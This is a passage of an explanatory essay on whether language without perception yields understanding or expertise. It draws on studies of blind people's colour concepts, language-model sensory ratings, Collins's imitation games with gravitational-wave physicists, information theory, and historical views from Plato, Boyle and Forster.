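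But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same colour and that two books might well not be. To check that people weren't relying on remembered facts about familiar things, the researchers invented an island and objects that its inhabitants used, such as green gems called "Enly" that supplied power. Participants had to guess whether the next gem would also be green, and blind and sighted people again gave similar answers. They also gave similar explanations for the colours of real things. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and about a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see.

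Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, concluded from this that talking to others conveys an understanding of colour better than it conveys isolated facts about colour (National Eye Institute, *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, 2021). Locke's followers had assumed that blind people could pick up such facts from conversation but would never understand colour deeply. Bedny seems right if understanding means knowing what colours are for and when they vary. The experiments didn't test whether anyone knew what yellow looks like, which Locke would probably have cared about most.

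Words may also carry some associations that are harder to explain. Sighted people tend to judge that red is heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind since early in life do so too, though less strongly. So people can acquire at least some of the association without seeing either colour.

### What touch and gesture add

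Most of these tests require answers in words, which may favour people who learned from words. Two studies from 2025 used other methods to look for traces of perception.

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from an early age and 17 sighted ones about 100 nouns, such as "goat", "velvet" and "petrol". Participants rated from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience each thing through sight, touch, hearing, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The blind group's average rating for sight was 4.09 and the sighted group's was 4.36, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.35 against 2.74. Their touch ratings were higher in every category except animals, perhaps because few people have handled animals such as alligators.

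In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to act out each word without speaking. Blind people produced gestures for fewer animals and large objects such as bridges, but the groups did not clearly differ on things people can handle, such as spoons. Their styles of gesture also differed. For the spoon, sighted people typically pretended to eat with it, while blind people cupped their hands to show its hollow shape.

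The same participants then listed the features of each thing, and the blind and sighted people's lists overlapped a great deal. Blind people mentioned the shapes of large objects more often than sighted people did, although they had been less likely to trace those shapes in the air. Mamus and colleagues suggest that people can learn from language that a thing has a certain shape without gaining the kind of knowledge needed to draw its outline. That is plausible, but blind participants also traced fewer outlines of objects they had held, so some of the difference may be because drawing in the air is a habit of sighted people.

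### How many colours does a fairy-tale book have?

Blind people still have four other senses, so results with them can't show what words alone can teach. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues also tested a language model with no senses, a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked the model, 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have.

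The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours served a purpose on one object but not on the other. For example, a fairy-tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects on which many colours served a purpose. Individual sighted people's answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the average answers of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for blind people's answers. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted individuals.

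Text contains a fair amount of information about colourfulness, and a system can extract some of it without seeing, touching or smelling anything. But people and GPT-4 don't seem to reach their answers in quite the same way. GPT-4's estimates of how much more colourful one member of a pair was than the other correlated 0.60 with blind people's and only 0.23 with sighted people's, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 also gave an extremely high number of colours for scrapbooking tape.

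The researchers also asked for reasons. A sighted person said of fairy-tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind person said that these books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. It had learned to continue text in the way people who have handled many manuals write. The rest of its answer, which described a base colour, an accent colour and black text, is sensible.

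On arbitrary facts, language models do much better than blind people. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, whereas half the blind participants in the earlier study didn't call bananas yellow. Smaller models sometimes give "green" for a banana because they follow raw word counts, and writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. The largest models can apparently avoid this error because they were trained on so much text. One estimate puts the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020, at 20,000 years of human reading. How much can be learned from words alone therefore depends partly on the amount of text, and no human can read that much.

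### The dictionary and the octopus

Two well-known arguments hold that no amount of reading would be enough. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Harnad concluded that some words must connect to things through perception, and that definitions can then teach the others. A person who can recognise horses and stripes, and then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could pick out a zebra at first sight.

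The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the argument for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

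A may not notice for some time, because small talk is predictable. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can reply with general praise. But one day A writes that an angry bear is coming and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out anything useful to say. For Bender and Koller, meaning links words to what a speaker intends to communicate, usually about something outside language, and the octopus has had access only to the words.

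Harnad's argument fits the studies of blind people fairly well. Blind people have touched feathers and legs, so a few words can give them a good idea of an ostrich. But they have no experience from which to build an idea of colour, and their knowledge of animals' colours is patchy. Harnad's argument less easily explains how much they do know about colour, including that red is closer to orange than to blue. People seem able to learn how colours relate to each other without perceiving any of them.

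The octopus thought experiment has been a poor prediction of what machines would say, since current language models give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two people, who never mentioned bears, while the models were trained on safety leaflets and accounts by people who had met bears. Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2023 that earlier language models could predict human judgments about sensations in six modalities. An early text-only program did much worse. The psychologist Gary Lupyan and two colleagues had used it to argue that word patterns carry visual knowledge, but Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) pointed out in *Reply to Lewis et al* that it attributed feathers to goldfish, a mistake no person made.

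Bender and Koller could reply that good advice doesn't show understanding, since the people who wrote the leaflets understood them and the model only recombines their words. That is fair, but it makes the argument less relevant to someone who wants to learn from the text. In their own story, A is the one who makes sense of the octopus's messages. A reader who has seen bears and held sticks can understand advice about them whether or not the sender does. The reader has trouble when the advice depends on something that nobody wrote down, such as how heavy these particular sticks are.

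### Can models rate what they have never felt?

Psychologists have long asked people to rate how strongly a word brings each sense or part of the body to mind. They call the average ratings *norms*, and researchers now use them to compare models with people across thousands of words.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two sets of norms. Of the 18 scales, six asked about the senses, five asked about actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the mouth, and seven didn't ask directly about perception or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of individual people to see whether a model and a person agreed any less than two people did.

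The models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for bodily action. Two likely reasons for the decline are that people write less about how they move than about how things look, and that they learn movement mainly by doing it.

The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and an early version of Gemini, all now several generations old. GPT-4 did far better than the totals suggest. It matched people on every general scale, on four of the six senses and on two of the five kinds of bodily action. The other three models matched people on none of the senses or kinds of action.

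Xu and colleagues suspected that pictures had helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely connected with sight, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. The newer models probably also differed from the older ones in size and in other parts of their training, so the effect of the pictures is hard to isolate. Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as trained on text and images, but Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as trained only on text. If that version was also trained on images, its answers about fairy-tale books are weaker evidence about what words alone can teach.

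Newer models narrow the gap on ratings but show another one. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract nouns such as "justice". They gave the models a task that psychologists had earlier given people, which was to list whatever properties or situations each noun brought to mind. They then sorted the answers into types, such as sensations and movements, emotions and inner states, social situations, and word associations.

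The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. No model's pattern of answers correlated more than 0.38 with the human pattern, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The human answers came from a study in German and the models worked in English, which might explain some of the difference. But a second experiment with other words and another way of classifying the answers gave nearly the same result.

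When the researchers gave the models a list of scales and asked for ratings, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people. The models evidently have much of the relevant information but don't produce it unprompted, so their lack of a body can't fully explain why they differ from people. Models that had been through only the first stage of training, before developers turn them into assistants, were moderately closer to people. Part of the difference may come from how companies train models to answer questions, which is easier to change than the lack of a body.

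The ratings themselves are easy to change. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of English words. They then compared which words were similar according to the model's ratings and according to people's, and found that agreement had risen from 0.192 to 0.724. For the word "shouter", the original model gave fairly even ratings across the senses and body parts, while the retrained one gave high ratings for hearing and the mouth, as people do.

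Training on Dutch ratings also raised agreement on English words to 0.577, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. The model's ratings of bodily action improved along with the rest. Its taste ratings improved less, probably because most words have almost nothing to do with taste, which left the model little to learn from. When the researchers presented the human judgments as questions and answers instead, the model's ratings barely improved. This would be odd if the training had taught the model something general about shouting, for example, since a person who knows what shouting involves can use that knowledge in either format.

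### Giving the same rating as someone who has felt it

Wu and colleagues describe the retrained model as more "embodied". But the training gave it only numbers that people had assigned to words, and no new contact with sound, food or movement. If people's ratings of a few thousand words can bring a model's ratings most of the way to human ones, those human ratings are facts about people that a text can pass on, much like the fact that most visitors find a certain ridge frightening.

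Speed and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote their instructions. Earlier researchers had asked participants how strongly "you" experience each thing through sight. Speed and colleagues assumed that blind participants would then always answer 0, so they asked how strongly *people* experience it. Blind participants gave an average of 4.09, close to the sighted group's figure. They knew how other people experience goats, though they could not see goats themselves. Xu and colleagues worded their instructions to the models similarly, asking, for example, how arousing "human beings think each word is". A correct answer gives readers a useful description of human experience, but it is not evidence that the model has had that experience.

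A poor match doesn't show that experience is missing, either. Blind people's ratings for touch differed from sighted people's, most likely because blind people use touch more. Chlapanis and colleagues' models might list fewer emotions than people do because of how their developers trained them to answer.

Even a perfect set of ratings would not capture the ability of Harnad's zebra-spotter to recognise something by sight. Someone might rate "marigold" exactly as gardeners do, know that marigolds are yellow and explain why a bright colour benefits a flower, and still be unable to pick a marigold out of a flower bed.

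## Can expertise or discovery come from language without observation?

Someone who can discuss marigolds but can't identify one would make a poor gardener, but might pass for one in conversation. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has spent much of his career studying people who can discuss a field but can't practice it, partly because he was one of them. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples that moving masses make in space and time. By the late 1990s he could argue with them about their detectors, although he couldn't do their calculations or help them build anything.

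Collins uses the term *interactional expertise* for mastery of a specialist group's language without the ability to do its work. People who can do the work have *contributory expertise*. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) argues that interactional expertise is more common than it sounds. Managers of large scientific projects use it to choose between technologies they have never worked on. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions uses it when she fits her work to that of colleagues in other specialties.

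A group couldn't have a language for talking about tennis if nobody played it. But Collins thinks an individual who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could in principle come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player just by talking with players. "Understand" here covers what someone can show in conversation, including sound technical judgement, but not the ability to play. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the general version of this claim the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that no test using only language could distinguish a person with full interactional expertise from a practitioner. They offer it as a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and they now think it needs adjusting for conditions that affect how the brain develops in infancy.

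### Passing for someone else

Collins tests for interactional expertise with the *imitation game*, which he adapted from the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the judge's own group and answers naturally, while the other belongs to a different group and pretends. The judge then guesses which is which. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, score a set of games by the pass rate:

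pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

The total includes judges who answer "don't know". The pass rate is 0% if the judges are always right and 100% if they are wrong as often as right.

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, tried the game on colour blindness and on perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, but most people with ordinary colour vision have rarely heard a colour-blind person describe what they see. People with perfect pitch likewise grow up surrounded by people without it. If conversation is what matters, colour-blind people should pass as colour-perceivers more easily than the reverse, and people with perfect pitch should find it easier to hide the ability than others find it to fake. As predicted,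 judges could not distinguish pretenders who had spent their lives among the judges' own group from real members, but could pick out pretenders who had not. The games involved few players.

Blind people produced the same pattern. Their pass rate was 86% when they pretended to be sighted, against 13% for sighted people who pretended to be blind. By the formula above, 86% would mean about 57 right guesses and 43 wrong ones in every hundred, and 13% would mean 93 or 94 right ones. Collins and Evans had chosen blindness as a hard case where they expected their hypothesis to fail, and they write that they were surprised when it didn't.

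A later experiment was less favourable to blind pretenders. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to think aloud about crossing a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. Sighted judges detected blind pretenders more often than chance, with a sensitivity of 0.67, where 0 is guessing. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity would be right about 63% of the time. Blind judges had a sensitivity of 0.94 for sighted pretenders, equivalent to about 68%. Blind people therefore passed somewhat better than sighted people, but the difference was much smaller than in the earlier games.

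The descriptions suggest how judges spotted the sighted pretenders. One pretender mentioned listening for traffic and the beep of the crossing signal, which anybody might think of. A blind participant described hoping that cars in the nearest lane would go straight ahead, because they would then shield her from cars turning left. Blind participants' descriptions averaged 338 words, compared with 184 for the sighted imitations. But the judges couldn't ask questions, so passing may have been easier than in a proper imitation game. The experiment also tested knowledge of only one practical task, crossing a street, which requires far more care from blind people than from sighted people.

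Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had worked on the 2006 experiments, later doubted Collins's explanation of them. He and a co-author, Lima, argued that the results depend heavily on the judges' skill at asking questions. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can use this mistaken belief to trap a pretender. Someone with ordinary colour vision has no such trap ready. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) reply that the colour-blind judge learned about the belief by talking to people who hold it, which is itself interactional expertise. They add that a colour-blind pretender must still give plausible answers. Both replies seem right, but Ribeiro and Lima's point still matters for interpreting the scores. When a pretender passes, it means that these judges didn't find a gap in his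 knowledge, and better questions might have found one.

### Seven questions about gravitational waves

An argument from 2000, which Collins and Evans reprint, illustrates how Collins could find a weak point in a technical claim without calculating anything. Barry Barish was directing LIGO, an American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. He told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level that LIGO needed, so the rest was a matter of building it longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement of the laser light that the large detectors would require. It hadn't. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring new sources of noise, though he considered them a technical nuisance and not a fundamental obstacle.

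Collins later tested this ability. A gravitational wave physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field, and nine more physicists compared the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. By the formula above, this gives a pass rate of 122%.

The rules of the game helped the sociologist pass as a physicist. They banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and someone edited obvious signs of style out of the answers. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, the reviewer objects that a single mathematical problem would have exposed him. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists don't need mathematics, but an experimental gravitational wave physicist told the reviewer that it was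 central to his work. The reviewer would also rather have a physicist from another field referee a technical paper than a sociologist who can pass the game.

Collins played the Imitation Game again in 2015, this time including some physicists from other fields. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports the marks out of 32 for eight new questions, such as whether a single detector could determine the position and distance of a continuous source.

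| Who answered | Average mark from gravitational wave physicists | Average mark from social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers had sat through seminars on gravitational waves and done plenty of physics, yet they scored only two marks more than the social scientists. This counts against the reviewer's confidence in general training in physics, at least for questions of this kind. It doesn't settle who would make the better referee, since a referee may have to check a calculation. In the right-hand column, markers who didn't know the field gave everyone about the same score, so they couldn't have used the answers to find out whom to trust.

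### Why Collins thinks he had to be there

Collins doesn't think he could have learned this from the journals. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field what they thought of it and found he was the only one who had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so low that the others ignored the paper. It looked respectable, and almost twenty years later it passed the automated screening of the main physics preprint server. Only someone who knew the people involved could know that the field had dismissed it.

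He thinks this kind of judgement fades faster than technical knowledge and is harder to restore. When physicists began emailing each other about the first real detection, in September 2015, he saved 104 messages from 45 people in the first two days. He knew only about 20 of them. He could follow the sentences but often couldn't tell how seriously to take them, because he didn't know who was usually right or who had a stake in the matter.

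His technical knowledge was also out of date. One of the eight questions asked which kinds of noise a detector could avoid by going underground, and Collins was so sure of his answer that he marked the physicists down for theirs. He thought the main benefit was escaping the shifting gravitational pull of moving air. Specialists had accepted that view about ten years earlier but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins and Evans suggest that anyone who has only the language will slowly lose it without regular contact with those who do the work.

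Some of these examples support the need for conversation better than others. The newer account of ground ripples, which Collins quotes, was in print by 2011, so a diligent reader could have corrected the mistake without speaking to anyone. A language model with a search tool might do so in seconds. The verdict on Weber supports Collins better, because the physicists had expressed it by not writing anything. Specialists also pass on tacit knowledge in conversation, some of which they couldn't write down. But much of what Collins learned over coffee probably went unwritten only because nobody had a reason to write it down.

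### What language models missed about detectors

In 2016, Collins described fluent speech as "a distant dream" for computers. By 2026, language models were extremely fluent, and he and four colleagues, including two physics professors, published a warning about them, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026). They asked a range of models whether detectors like LIGO could pick up a wave that expands and contracts symmetrically, as if breathing. Most of the answers blandly described how such detectors work. Some included suggestions that overlooked facts everyone in the field takes for granted, such as that nobody can turn a detector with four-kilometre arms to face another way.

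They also tested the models with a false premise. They told them that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses paired with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked for a journal paper announcing the discovery. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO couldn't have made the detection, because such a heavy system would produce waves at too low a frequency for the search to include.

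A physicist would presumably have objected at once, but the researchers didn't give the same request to any physicists, or to any of the astronomers who had done so poorly in 2015. Collins and colleagues concede that it took considerable expertise to think of these questions. A model asked to write a paper may also go along with a false premise that it would reject if asked about it directly. The researchers' article now explains both errors, so a later model could learn from text to avoid them, and the same could happen with other unstated knowledge whenever a specialist writes it down.

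They also set up versions of ChatGPT to treat selected fringe physics papers as authoritative, and had physicists mark the answers out of ten. One question was whether the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, can be expressed in terms of a constant from the study of crystals. The physicists regard any match as a coincidence. The fringe version answered yes in fluent, detailed prose and got 0 from both markers, while ordinary ChatGPT got 7 and 8. Across the questions, the fringe versions mostly scored between 0 and 2, and ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10.

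The fringe versions were following instructions, so their low marks don't show that a model without those instructions would accept such papers. A student told to trust the same papers might do no better. But the result does show that fluency is different from knowledge, since the fringe versions wrote as confidently as ordinary ChatGPT. Collins and colleagues think ordinary ChatGPT got good marks because mainstream physics dominates what people have written about physics online. If so, its judgement about what to believe came from the community of physicists, and it will be least reliable where physicists have written little.

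### Can reworking reports add anything?

The kind of expertise Collins describes is largely knowing what other people already know. But discovery requires something nobody has yet reported, and according to information theory, there is a limit to how much of that anyone can learn from old reports.

Take the footbridge again. Let X be its actual state, up or down. Let Y be all the reports that anyone has made about it, and Z a text that a system composes from those reports. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) measures how much the reports reduce uncertainty about the bridge, in bits. If the text depends on the bridge only by way of the reports, then

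I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. In words, reworking reports cannot add information about the world that the reports lack. The proof is short. The information that reports and text together carry about the bridge can be split up in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information the text adds for someone who already has the reports. It is zero because the text was made from the reports and nothing else that bears on the bridge. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

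Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be up or down, and the only evidence is a report from a walker who is right 90% of the time. The report provides about 0.53 bits of information about the bridge's position, compared with 1 bit for certainty. If a system rewrites the report and reverses its meaning one time in ten, the new version is right 82% of the time and provides only about 0.32 bits. A better system could avoid that loss, but it could not get more than 0.53 bits from the report.

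Y includes every report, so the limit allows generated text to tell a reader more than any single report could. If three walkers report independently and each is right 90% of the time, a system that goes with the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Its answer carries 0.82 bits, which is more than any one walker's report carries but no more than all three contain together. Few readers have time to collect every report, so generated text can easily tell them things they didn't know. The inequality stops applying when a system reads the river gauge itself, because information then reaches the text without passing through anyone's report.

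### Why mathematics is different

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Most people can't see this at a glance, but anyone who knows the number already has, in the information theorist's sense, all the information there is about its factors. Working them out removes no uncertainty about the world, but it does bring out something the number already implied. The data-processing inequality places no limit on how hard or how valuable that may be.

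In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes how he found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

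Mathematicians had wanted to know this for more than a century and a half, so a system trained on human writing clearly can produce something new. No one had to observe anything outside the computer to find or check the proof. But the walker can't use the same method to learn that a flood carried off a footbridge, because that fact doesn't follow from any set of axioms.

### From the library to the laboratory

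Medicine lies somewhere in between, since published findings can together suggest something that none of their authors noticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In people with Raynaud's disease, the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. One group of papers reported that these patients tend to have thicker blood than normal and platelets that clump more easily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two literatures were almost unconnected. Swanson read both and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

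Swanson had no patients and made no measurements. He combined information that was already in print but scattered, so he didn't violate the inequality. But his conclusion didn't follow from the papers in the way that 83 and 97 follow from 8,051. Fish oil might have thinned the blood too little to matter, or the thick blood might have been a result of the disease rather than a cause. *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (DiGiacomo et al., 1989) reports a trial in which patients took either fish oil or olive oil and were exposed to cold. Fish oil delayed the attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no other cause, but not in those who had it because of another illness. Swanson found a good question by reading, but the answer, including the difference between the two groups of patients, came from the trial.

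Protein design now shows the same division of labour on a larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how its general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design new proteins to bind to chosen targets, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), about one design in nine bound to its target.

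That is an impressive result for molecules that had never existed, and the models must have drawn a lot of usable knowledge from earlier biologists' work. Yet the failed designs presumably looked reasonable too, or nobody would have tested them. The developers could not get the 11% figure from the models, and someone had to make the proteins and measure them. One in nine may be plenty for a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates cheaply. A reader with a single generated answer and no way to test it is in a much worse position.

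A system can also improve its answers by asking for observations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Each result it requests adds information about the patient that the first report didn't contain, and it seems to be very good at choosing what to ask. But people had already examined the patients, drawn the blood and looked at the scans, and the system could only request observations that people had collected.

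### Does a system that acts in the world have experience?

David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that AI systems should gather their own observations. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers are running out of knowledge to extract from human writing, and that a system which imitates people will inherit their mistakes. They want systems to act over long periods, observe what happens and learn from the consequences. At present, a human rater often judges a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would prefer feedback from someone who has eaten the cake or, for other tasks, a measurement such as a heart rate or an exam result.

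This directly answers the objection based on the data-processing inequality, because a system that acts and observes gets its own information from the world. But one of their main examples, Google DeepMind's mathematical system AlphaProof, doesn't observe the world. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more by working with a program that checks them. It learned by trial and error, but all of its trials took place inside mathematics, where observation wasn't needed.

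Whether such learning counts as first-hand experience depends on whether perceiving and doing are enough, or whether the system must also undergo something. A robot that wades into the stream, slips, and places its foot differently next time is plainly doing something, and it comes close to what Edward Reed had in mind. But crossing successfully wouldn't settle whether the robot undergoes anything, just as perfect ratings for "marigold" wouldn't show that the rater had seen one.

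Whether a robot feels the cold hardly matters to a walker who wants to know if the bridge is down. A robot at the stream can detect the missing planks either way, and its report would add to what people know about the valley. Crossing the ford is less simple because the robot, like any other expert, could give the walker a description of its skill but not the skill itself.

The description might also suit a body unlike the reader's. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't understand it. Collins and Evans think this is because most of the lion's friends would be lions, with lions' bodies and interests, and that a lion raised among people could learn to talk about chairs as people do. Similarly, if robots made most river crossings and wrote most of the reports, "easy to ford" would come to mean easy for a robot. A robot weighing 200 kilos could truthfully call a current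 weak, though a person might find it strong.

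## Did writing, print and television replace first-hand experience?

If robots ever write most of the reports about river crossings, it will be the latest of many changes in how people learn about places they haven't been. Writing, print and television each let more people learn about more things without going to see them. Critics of each feared that people would stop going, or would stop noticing the difference between seeing something and being told about it. Enough time has passed to check whether those fears came true.

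### Plato on reading without a teacher

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and takes it to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will improve people's memories. Thamus expects the opposite, because people will rely on writing and stop exercising their memories. He adds that readers will gain "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom", since they will read about many things without being taught and think they know them.

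Socrates also complains that written words seem intelligent, but anyone who questions them gets the same answer every time. When a reader misunderstands or abuses a text, it "always needs its father to help it". He thinks writing is useful only for reminding people of what they already know.

Thamus was probably right about memory, since few people now learn long poems by heart. But Socrates was wrong that writing can only remind readers of what they already know. People constantly learn new things from books. Thamus's objection is also less about first-hand experience than it seems, because he compares reading with learning from a teacher. An Athenian teacher might know no more about Egypt than a reader could learn from a scroll.

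Phaedrus, the other speaker, accuses Socrates of making the Egyptian story up. Socrates replies that people used to be content to listen to an oak or a rock, "provided only it spoke the truth", but that Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking and where he comes from. Socrates is right that a statement's truth doesn't depend on who makes it, but Phaedrus's question is sensible for listeners who can't check the statement themselves.

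### Boyle's readers as witnesses

The London experimenters who founded the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, adopted the motto *Nullius in verba* in its charter of 1662. They were objecting to authority rather than to language, although the motto seems to reject reports altogether. The Society still explains it as "take nobody's word for it". Some writers have translated it as "there is nothing in words", but Dawes points out that the Latin means "on the word of no one".

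Paulson (2026) remarks in *Nullius in verba* that the motto looks "wildly hypocritical" at first glance, because the Society holds lectures and publishes journals. He notes that early members could at least bring a new telescope or prism to a meeting and show everyone what it did, which is hardly possible with modern science. But even in the 1660s, most people who knew about the Society's most famous experiments had not seen them.

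Robert Boyle performed those experiments with an air pump, a glass vessel of about 30 quarts on top of a brass cylinder. Each stroke of the piston drew out some of the air. The pump was expensive, it leaked, and its glass tended to crack. In *Seeing and Believing*, Shapin and Schaffer (1985) report Boyle's recipe for mending the glass with a paste of quicklime, cheese scrapings and water. In *Pump and Circumstance*, Shapin (1984) could trace no more than about seven such pumps in the decade after Boyle's first.

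Boyle therefore had to convince people who would never see one. He performed important experiments in front of witnesses and named them in print, including the mathematicians John Wallis and Christopher Wren. He also published instructions, often as letters to a nephew, so that readers could repeat the experiments. Hardly anyone managed to, and some seven years later he had heard of only "one or two engines" that worked.

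Boyle therefore relied on writing. He used what Shapin calls *virtual witnessing*, which means describing an experiment so clearly that readers no longer need to see or repeat it. Boyle reported small details at great length and apologised for being wordy. He paid for detailed engravings, one of which showed a dead mouse in the glass. He described leaks and failed trials so that readers would trust his accounts of the successful ones. He kept his results separate from his explanations, and used "perhaps" and "it seems" only for the explanations.

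Boyle's written reports conveyed facts well. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes rejected Boyle's whole method and insisted that the air pump never emptied the glass, but Boyle could point out that Hobbes hadn't denied any of the results. The reports were poor at teaching skill. Boyle described the pump as fully as he could, but readers still struggled to build one that worked, just as a walker who has read advice about fording a river still needs practice in the water.

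Print let thousands of people read about what a few had seen, but someone still had to watch the experiments with Boyle's air pump. Readers also had to trust that someone had, since a dishonest author could have invented details such as the leaks and the mouse. Boyle thought a witness needed both knowledge of what he reported and "faithfulness in truly delivering what he knows". Contemporaries judged this faithfulness partly by social rank. Shapin remarks that they believed Oxford professors more readily than Oxfordshire peasants.

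### Forster's lecture on the sea

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined a society that has largely given up first-hand experience. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and a form of video call. Vashti, who lectures on Australian music from her armchair, sees no reason to visit her son Kuno when she can already see him on a glowing plate. When she does fly to see him, she asks the attendant to cover the window, saying that the Himalayas give her no ideas.

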